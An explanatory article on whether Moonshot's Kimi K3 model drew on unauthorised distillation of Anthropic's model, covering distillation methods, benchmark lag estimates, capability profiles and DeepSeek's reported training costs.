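# Did a state-linked AI developer build its model itself, or with hidden help from a rival lab?

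## What does it mean for a model's capability to be independent?

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot AI, a private company in Beijing, released a language model called Kimi K3. In a launch post on its Kimi site, the company ranked K3 behind only two American models. A week later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the US government had information that Moonshot had used Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, to develop K3 (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he presented no evidence.

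These disputes are about a model's provenance, meaning where its capabilities came from, including the data, code and people that went into it. They tend to arise when a developer suddenly nears the best models in the world, and they intensify when the developer is state-linked, meaning that a government owns, funds, directs or can compel it. The answer matters for policy because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese AI. If K3 draws little on American models, those controls have held Moonshot back less than their designers hoped. If it draws heavily on them, Moonshot's pace depends partly on continued access to the companies it is trying to catch, and slowing it would be up to those companies as much as to the officials who enforce the chip controls.

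### How developers build a model, and where help can enter

A language model consists of weights, billions or trillions of numbers that together determine which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Developers set these numbers in stages.

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the largest share of the computing power. The weights start out random. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and a training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier Moonshot model that the company trained this way on 15.5 trillion tokens. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it follows instructions poorly.

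Others can contribute to a model before training begins, because its design may draw on their research. One of K3's two attention mechanisms, the parts that let a model relate distant words to each other, builds on work by DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. The other descends from a line of published research that includes Mamba-2, by American academics, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report. Others can also contribute through the training text. The web now holds a lot of prose written by chatbots, so a rival's outputs can enter a data set by accident, which is one form of contamination.

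A developer can also skip most of pre-training by starting from someone else's weights, a practice called weight reuse. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its model Composer 2 this way. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and continued pre-training it on mostly code (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

Post-training then shapes behaviour and skills. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as a question with a good answer or a programming task with every step of its solution. Another model often writes these examples. The American developer Arcee AI states in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) that part of its fine-tuning data came from "stronger teacher models". The South Korean developer Motif drew mainly on Nemotron, a family of data sets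 from the chipmaker Nvidia, for the model it describes in *Motif 3* (2026).

The amount of data used at this stage can be tiny. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples for further training a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters describes the case in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens of text, so an outsider who looks for large amounts of data from a rival may miss help this small.

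In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, such as when its code passes a set of tests. Learning from its own attempts leaves less room for plain copying, but a rival's model can still write the tasks or judge the attempts. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one such method. The stronger model answers a prompt several times, the weaker one makes its own attempts at the same prompt, and the developer scores those attempts using guidance drawn from the stronger model's answers.

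### What distillation is

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers and learning from its feedback are both forms of distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *KDFP* (2026) traces the technique to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006, who used large models to generate data for training small ones. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues recast the problem as one of matching probabilities. For a prompt $x$, the teacher assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability $p_T(y|x)$ and the student assigns it $p_S(y|x)$. Training then reduces the gap between the two, which they measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

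$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y|x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y|x)}{p_S(y|x)}$$

The sum is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly.

A developer needs the teacher's probabilities to compute the divergence above directly. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls methods that use these probabilities or other internals white-box distillation, and methods that use only the teacher's text black-box distillation. A company that rents a rival's model over the internet normally has only the text. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers minimises $-\log p_S(y|x)$, and the average of that quantity over all the answers the teacher might give equals the divergence plus a constant that the student cannot affect. So with enough answers, copying text pulls the student towards the same target as matching probabilities would, though with few answers it does so only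 roughly, and only on the kinds of question the developer asked.

Developers also often distil their own models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distils the experts into a single model. Moonshot did something similar with K3, according to arxiviq. The word "distillation" in a technical report is therefore not an admission of wrongdoing. The accusations concern unauthorised distillation, which means distilling a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of use or access rules.

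### Routes from open to covert

Outside help can reach a developer by at least eight routes. The table runs roughly from the most open to the most hidden.

| Route | What the developer gains | Where it enters | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Designs and training methods | Before pre-training, and at every later stage | Lawful |
| Open-weight models | Weights to build on, or a teacher to run at will | In place of pre-training, or in post-training | Lawful within the licence |
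| Lawfully bought outputs | A teacher's answers | Mostly post-training | Lawful if the seller's terms permit the use |
| Hiring | Skill, and a sense of what works | Every stage | Lawful, provided that secrets stay behind |
| Unauthorised distillation | A teacher's answers | Mostly post-training | Against the provider's rules; officials and experts dispute whether it is theft |
| Stolen trade secrets | Code, data recipes, records of failed experiments | Every stage | Illegal |
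| Stolen weights | The finished model | In place of all or most training | Illegal |
| Secret cooperation by the rival | Any of the above, with consent | Any stage | Depends on export controls and on what the parties told regulators and investors |

Most of the legal argument is about unauthorised distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios himself called distillation legitimate when it produces smaller, more efficient models, but objected to the "large-scale, covert" kind. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts answered that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so there was nothing to steal. A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson also objected, saying that the American threats had no legal backing and that many American firms had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry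 of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

Reuters notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A developer that ignores such terms has broken a contract. A prosecutor would need further grounds to treat that as theft, perhaps trade-secret law or deception in opening the accounts.

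The limits on what a new hire may bring from a former employer are also unclear. An engineer is allowed to take everything she has learned about which experiments are worth running, but not the experiment logs. Much of what a laboratory would most like to protect falls somewhere between the two.

Whether a source of help is legal does not affect how much it helps. Ten thousand answers from another model train a student model equally well whether or not the contract allowed their use. Published research, which nobody objects to, has probably helped every developer more than any theft has helped a single developer.

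### Degrees of state link

"State-linked" covers very different relationships. State institutes have the closest links to government. One example is the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models. The government owns it and sets its purpose.

SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company with private shareholders, has a looser tie to the state. It built its model A.X K1 for a government programme that supports competing teams to develop home-grown models. The state has a stake in the result and some say over the rules, but the company runs the work. SK Telecom also had outside help, which it disclosed. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) states that the English examples for ordinary instruction-following came mainly from open-source collections, and that open-source models supplied short, direct responses.

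Moonshot's ties to the state are even weaker. It is a private firm, and its clearest tie is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. The existence of this power is not evidence that anyone has used it. American developers are also subject to compulsory powers, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. If legal exposure alone were enough, nearly every AI developer would count as state-linked, so how closely a developer is tied to the state matters more than whether it is called state-linked.

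The evidence suggests that the Chinese state encourages distillation, but not that it directs it. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a manufacturing policy package that includes support for distillation in industry, but Reuters found no Chinese government document that instructs companies to distil American models. Developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. Three American security agencies wrote in September 2026 that the practice was "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, but awareness is well short of direction.

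### Independence as a counterfactual

Every developer builds on others' work, so a model can only be independent of some particular help. A capability is independent of a rival lab to the extent that the developer would have reached it at about the same time without that lab's help.

Put as arithmetic, the causal share of the help is the part of a gain that would be missing without it:

$$\text{causal share} = \frac{\text{score with help} - \text{score without help}}{\text{score with help} - \text{earlier score}}$$

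Suppose a developer's last model scored 40 on a test and its new one scores 70, but the new model would have scored 64 without a rival's outputs. The help then accounts for 6 of the 30 points gained, a causal share of one fifth. Another measure is the time saved, which is three months if the developer would have reached 70 by itself three months later. The two measures can diverge, because a small gap in score may correspond to a long delay when progress is slow.

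"Score without help" is the hard term to estimate, because a developer that loses one teacher can find a substitute. It can query an open-weight model, pay people to write examples or, as DeepSeek does, train its own expert models. The developer loses only the difference between the rival's help and the next best substitute, which may be large or close to nothing.

For the same reason, causal shares need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a developer trains on answers from a closed American model and answers from an open-weight one, and either set would have been enough. Removing either set alone makes no difference, so each has a causal share of zero, even though removing both would make the model fail. By contrast, if a borrowed base model and a rival's worked examples are each useless without the other, each has a share of 100 per cent.

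The share of a model's capability that comes from a rival also varies by skill, so a single figure for the whole model would hide the differences. According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities but can carry over selected ones. A developer might therefore owe a rival most of its progress in coding and almost none in Korean grammar.

Whether a developer received help and how much of the model's capability is due to that help are therefore separate questions that call for different evidence. A log or a witness might establish whether somebody sent the queries. The causal share depends on what would have happened without the help, which no log records. Only a finding that the developer received no help answers both questions, since the causal share is then zero.

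Knowing that a model received help doesn't tell us how much the help mattered. Receipt is certain in Cursor's case, because the company says it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. But the causal share of that choice depends on how well Composer 2 would have turned out on the next best open-weight model. Cursor did try its continued pre-training on a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba, at three levels of computing power, to learn how that stage affects later reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show how a full-sized Composer would have scored on a different base. If a model picked up a rival's turns of phrase from contaminated web text, that also counts as receipt, but its causal share could be practically zero.

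People on opposite sides of the Chinese dispute sometimes differ only on the second question. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations did not deny that it happens, but replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

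Moonshot's explanation of K3 leaves the same gap. In the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), the company claims an improvement of about 2.5 times over K2 in scaling efficiency, roughly the return a model gets on its training computation. It credits this to the new architecture and "refined training and data recipes". An outsider can download the weights and study the architecture, but the abstract doesn't state how much of the improvement came from the data recipes or whose outputs went into them.

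## What can benchmark scores reveal?

Disputes about provenance usually start with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Anyone can give K3 and its American competitors the same tasks and compare the results. Evaluators use the comparison to estimate how far behind a follower is. Some observers also look for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that would point to a particular teacher model.

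### How evaluators measure lag

A follower's lag is the time between a leading model reaching a score and the follower matching it. Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States. *How far behind are open models* (Ihle, 2026) found that its results for the period since mid-2024 barely changed when the comparison was restricted to Chinese open-weight models.

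Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The 5 per cent rule favours the open-weight model, and a stricter rule, which requires that model's central estimate to be higher than the leader's, gives six months.

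CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from a table of results, then compares the dates at which leading American and Chinese models reached the same level. This method put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about fourteen times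 as high.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates how far an open-weight model is behind by finding the older closed model with the most similar results. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute concluded that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025.

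That range slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is. On the narrow tasks, V4 Pro matched a model five months older, but in The Last Ones it did worse than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber skills. UK AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them.

The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of method. One example is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) quotes the developer's own claim alongside the agency's measurements. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

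| Who made the estimate | Basis | Closest older model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Its own account of coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Science, mathematics, software and cyber tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

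So the same model was two or seven months behind, depending on the source. More recent estimates are closer to seven. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills as of October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch also put the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

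All of these figures measure how old a leading model was when a follower matched it, so they can't show how long the follower will need to match today's leader. They also leave out models that leading companies have built but not released, so the gap between the laboratories themselves may be larger.

### Inflated scores on public tests

Part of the spread in the table comes from tests whose questions are public. The questions and discussions of their answers are on the web, so they can enter the pre-training text, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, or try several versions of the model and keep whichever scores best on it.

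Developers who run the tests themselves also have the advantage of choosing the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps. *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Gradient, gives the example of K3's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Moonshot reported 88.3 using its own harness, while Vals AI, an evaluation company that uses one harness for every model, measured 80.9.

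An evaluator can correct for memorised answers by writing new questions and keeping them unpublished, as CAISI did when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had reported that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The extra six months came largely from tests that are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software faults, V4 Pro solved 74 per cent and Opus 4.6 solved 79 per cent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The two models scored within a point of each other on GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, but V4 Pro was 17 points behind on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen.

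Two precautions make CAISI's comparison more convincing. The agency committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so it is unlikely to have run the model badly.

Even so, memorisation and over-practice probably don't account for the whole difference between two months and eight. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, and it could have chosen favourable ones without training on any of them. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI drew from a public platform, so some of its weakness shows up on public material too. And on a test like GPQA Diamond, where every good model scores above 85 per cent, their scores can't differ by much.

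Ihle found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. He set thresholds on each one, usually every five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

Ihle acknowledges that the true effect of publication may be smaller than that. Evaluators who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes introduce subtle faults. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and closed models may also have had some exposure to the abstract puzzles. Each of these problems would make the gap on private benchmarks look larger than it is.

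None of this means the followers' progress is illusory. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says the leading Chinese developers presumably focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to attribute their standing to that alone. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models commercially successful.

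Inflated benchmark scores can create the apparent leap that people then try to explain. If a developer seems to have caught up with the leaders but is actually eight months behind, there is less progress to explain. But higher scores on public tests than on unpublished ones don't show that the developer worked independently, because distillation could produce the same gap. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers to familiar kinds of question may do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

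### Why a short lag fits both explanations

If a follower is about six months behind, the lag could arise with or without copying. A developer that relied on copying would have to wait for the rival's model to appear, collect its answers and train on them. A competent developer could stay equally close without the rival's help by reading the published research, hiring experienced people and buying similar data. It would also know from the leader's release that the result is achievable, which saves it from spending months on approaches that might lead nowhere.

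A steady lag is no easier to interpret. Epoch's average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post by a company that sells AI services, compares open and closed models on 18 measures and finds an average lag of just under five months throughout. The lag would stay roughly constant if followers copied each new leader, but also if they drew on the same published ideas and growth in computing power as the leaders, with somewhat less of each.

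Moonshot's earlier record is weak evidence that it could build strong models on its own. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, eight months before K3. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's models rose from 145.6 in November to 148.2 in January and 151.6 in April 2026, or about one point a month. OpenAI's models improved at nearly the same rate between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each estimate is uncertain by several points, but there is no sudden jump before K3 that would need a special explanation.

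This record makes it less plausible that Moonshot was a weak developer that became a strong one only by copying a single American model in 2026. It can't rule out outside help, since Moonshot might have been receiving it all along.

### Kimi K3's strengths and weaknesses

A model's scores on individual skills might be better evidence than its average score of whether it was distilled, meaning trained on another model's answers. American companies train their models to refuse certain requests and run separate filters, called classifiers, that block others. A developer that distils such a model gets plenty of answers about ordinary programming but very few about breaking into computers. Its own model should therefore be weaker on subjects where requests were refused or blocked than on those the American model answers freely.

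The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this reasoning to the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a data set of Claude answers would contain little of that skill. K3's scores look roughly as this account predicts.

| Test | Skill | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
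|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Mixed professional and coding work | 74.7% | Claude Fable 5: 75.1% |
| CorpFin v2 | Finding answers in long credit agreements | 71.6% | Claude Fable 5: 71.8% |
| Legal Research Bench | Legal research | 44.2% | Claude Opus 5: 55.3% |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into working attacks | 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
| The Last Ones | Simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 of 32 | Leading US models: step 28.5 |

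The first three rows are Vals AI's measurements, as reported by Gradient, which also says that K3 came third of 76 models at building web applications from scratch. Vals AI does not publish the data for its own tests, so memorised answers probably do not explain K3's strength in coding. The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes. Its text gives K3's ExploitBench score as 32 per cent, and The Decoder gives the decimals and the American figure.

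ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running its own code on the target machine. K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the network simulation, K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best American models did so in six and seven.

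The institutes call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they compared K3 with abilities that ordinary customers can't use. This is the right comparison for the distillation argument because it shows skills that the supposed teacher has but would not pass on.

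However, the same scores have other explanations, including an ordinary lag behind leading models that had just improved quickly. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives ExploitBench scores of 38.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The two reports aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in one and 24 in the other. But K3 seems to have been less than ten points behind GPT-5.5, a model under three months old. A follower with a typical lag would score about that well, regardless of which questions its teacher model refused to answer.

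K3 is also behind in fields where American models answer freely, so refusals can't explain those weaknesses. Besides its weaker legal research, it ranked 18th of 76 models at assigning billing codes to medical records and 33rd of 90 on mortgage tax. Claude Opus 5 led all three tests, but it came out a week after K3, so K3 can't have been trained on its outputs. The exact gaps between the two therefore matter less than the fact that K3 is behind in all three fields.

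Gradient attributes this pattern to training priorities. Coding is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether code works, whereas training a model in legal or medical judgment requires expensive human experts. Gradient estimates that the American laboratories spend at least $10 billion to $15 billion a year on such expertise. The firm invests in companies that build on open models, which could bias its estimate, but its explanation doesn't depend on the exact sum.

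If Moonshot did distill Claude, it quite possibly didn't ask Claude about tax. But then the model's strengths and weaknesses would reflect what Moonshot wanted it to learn, and a developer with the same priorities would end up with much the same ones without using a teacher model.

Other open-weight models share K3's profile. Doubleword finds that open-weight models as a group went from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, while their lag on most other measures grew moderately. Many of their developers may have distilled American models, but all of them also had the same commercial reasons to focus on coding.

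Long tasks may be a separate difficulty. UK AISI notes that when a model stalls in a network simulation, the cause may be a lack of hacking skill or an inability to sustain a long plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the larger gap on long attacks as a sign that open models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. He co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the comparison. If he is right, K3 would do worse on any long and unfamiliar task, including harmless ones.

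At least one follower has also become strong in the kind of work that Anthropic's classifiers block. Epoch reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Either Z.ai taught the model this skill without examples from an American model, or the skill came from general programming ability. In both cases, a teacher model's refusals are a weaker barrier than the profile argument assumes.

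K3's profile is therefore only weak evidence of distillation. A better test would use pairs of tasks that are equally hard and need similar programming skills, but where Claude, the suspected teacher, answers one and refuses the other. If K3 scored much worse on the tasks that Claude's classifiers block, and models trained without Claude did not, training priorities would be a much less plausible explanation. The British and American institutes were measuring how dangerous K3 is, and did not report such a comparison.

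## What can a reported training cost reveal?

Training cost might provide a clue that benchmark scores don't, because a developer that nearly matches the leading labs while spending a small fraction as much may have relied on work they paid for. DeepSeek raised this suspicion. It is a private company that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer created and financed, and like Moonshot it is subject to Chinese law. In December 2024 it released a model called V3 and said training it had cost about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, which it had built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering, and the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent.

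### How DeepSeek reached $5.6 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying its GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. They compute as fast as the standard H100 but exchange data with one another more slowly.

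| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rent is hypothetical because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, the estimate for the same run would be $8.4 million.

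The report explicitly excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" from the sum. In an ablation, a developer removes or changes one part of a design to see what difference it makes. Because DeepSeek based the sum on an hourly rent, it also leaves out salaries and the full price of buying a cluster. DeepSeek says it never had to return the final run to an earlier saved copy, but any attempts it abandoned before that run would count as prior research.

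Some of the experiments left out of the reported cost were large. To test two design choices, DeepSeek trained four models, each with 229 billion parameters (weights), on more than 500 billion tokens each. By the formula below, the four runs together took about 9 per cent as much computation as V3's entire pre-training. The total for all such experiments is not public.

A rival's answers would most likely enter during post-training, which makes up less than 0.2 per cent of V3's reported training cost. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and an internal version of R1 generated the ones that involved reasoning. If a rival's model had written those instead, training on them would have taken about the same number of GPU-hours. Borrowed answers would save a developer the cost of building its own teacher model, but DeepSeek's figure probably leaves that cost out. V3's reported cost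 would therefore look much the same with or without distillation.

### Checking the figure

A standard rule gives the approximate amount of computation in a training run:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Two are for predicting the token, because the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. The other four are for learning from the prediction, when the training algorithm works backwards through the model and does about twice as much arithmetic. The rule ignores some smaller calculations, such as attention's comparisons between tokens.

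Only active parameters count because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Dividing this by the pre-training time gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of an H800's maximum at 16-bit precision. That is an ordinary rate for a large run.

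*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s, 11 times V3's total, and that its performance was comparable to V3's or worse. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3's design therefore explains why it needed so much less chip time. It is harder to explain why V3 performed at least as well. Part of the reason is that V3 has more parameters in total. Better data, which could include another model's answers, may also have contributed.

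*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict that training V3 would take 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because the paper used a lower price for chip time. GPU-hours are therefore a better basis for comparison than dollars.

A check like this can expose an impossible claim. If DeepSeek had reported 300,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have had to work faster than an H800 can. But it can't detect two false numbers that are consistent with each other. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the model's size, because its weights are public, but not the number of tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many GPU-hours as it reported, the arithmetic would still work.

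### R1's bill and DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek reported a cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 more hours to train R1 itself. Creating the fine-tuning examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

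The $294,000 excludes pilot experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using older chips. It also excludes the roughly $6 million cost of the base model, V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The low price of this stage was unsurprising. Eight months earlier, Amodei had written that producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and small amounts of spending still produced large gains. A low price would also fit the accusation, which DeepSeek denies, that R1 learned from OpenAI's answers, so it doesn't help settle that dispute.

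Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware costs are far larger than either bill. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. It puts the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

This estimate has several weaknesses. The authors introduce the number of chips with "we believe" and reserve the detailed analysis for a paid product. They identify about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, so most of the rest would have to be H20s, which have much less computing power. They also say DeepSeek still had many H20s on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading. Press accounts of the estimate differ, with heise online's *DeepSeek* tying the $1.6 billion to 60,000 chips and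 Deccan Herald giving $1.3 billion. Amodei's figure of about $1 billion for the Hopper chips is based on the same reported 50,000, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict the $5.6 million figure, which covers one V3 training run of less than two months. A fleet of chips serves many projects over several years. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone would provide 175 million GPU-hours a year, and V3 used 1.6 per cent of that. DeepSeek would have had enough computing time for many unreported experiments, which could account for much of V3's quality without any help from a rival.

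### Whether the trend predicted V3

A low training cost is surprising only if it is below what such a model was expected to cost at the time. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 cost about as much as the existing trend predicted. He had reasons to play down the achievement, because he is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for tighter export controls.

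Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time of V3. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by as much as if the training budget had been halved. He concluded that a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3's $5.6 million was on trend at best.

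The same reasoning gives an expected cost for any follower. If matching the leader costs $C_0$ at first and the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $N$ months it is

$$C(N) = \frac{C_0}{r^{N/12}}$$

Published values of $r$ vary widely. Amodei cites a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI that found 1.68. Patel and colleagues also use 4, but report Amodei as saying that $r$ can reach 10. Sonnet outscored the original GPT-4 15 months later at about a tenth of the price, which implies a value of 6.3 a year, although prices reflect profit margins as well as costs. The table applies all four values to a leading model that cost $30 million.

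| Yearly fall in cost | Expected cost after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | $23.1 million | $17.9 million | $13.8 million |
| 4-fold | $15.0 million | $7.5 million | $3.8 million |
| 6.3-fold | $11.9 million | $4.8 million | $1.9 million |
| 10-fold | $9.5 million | $3.0 million | $0.9 million |

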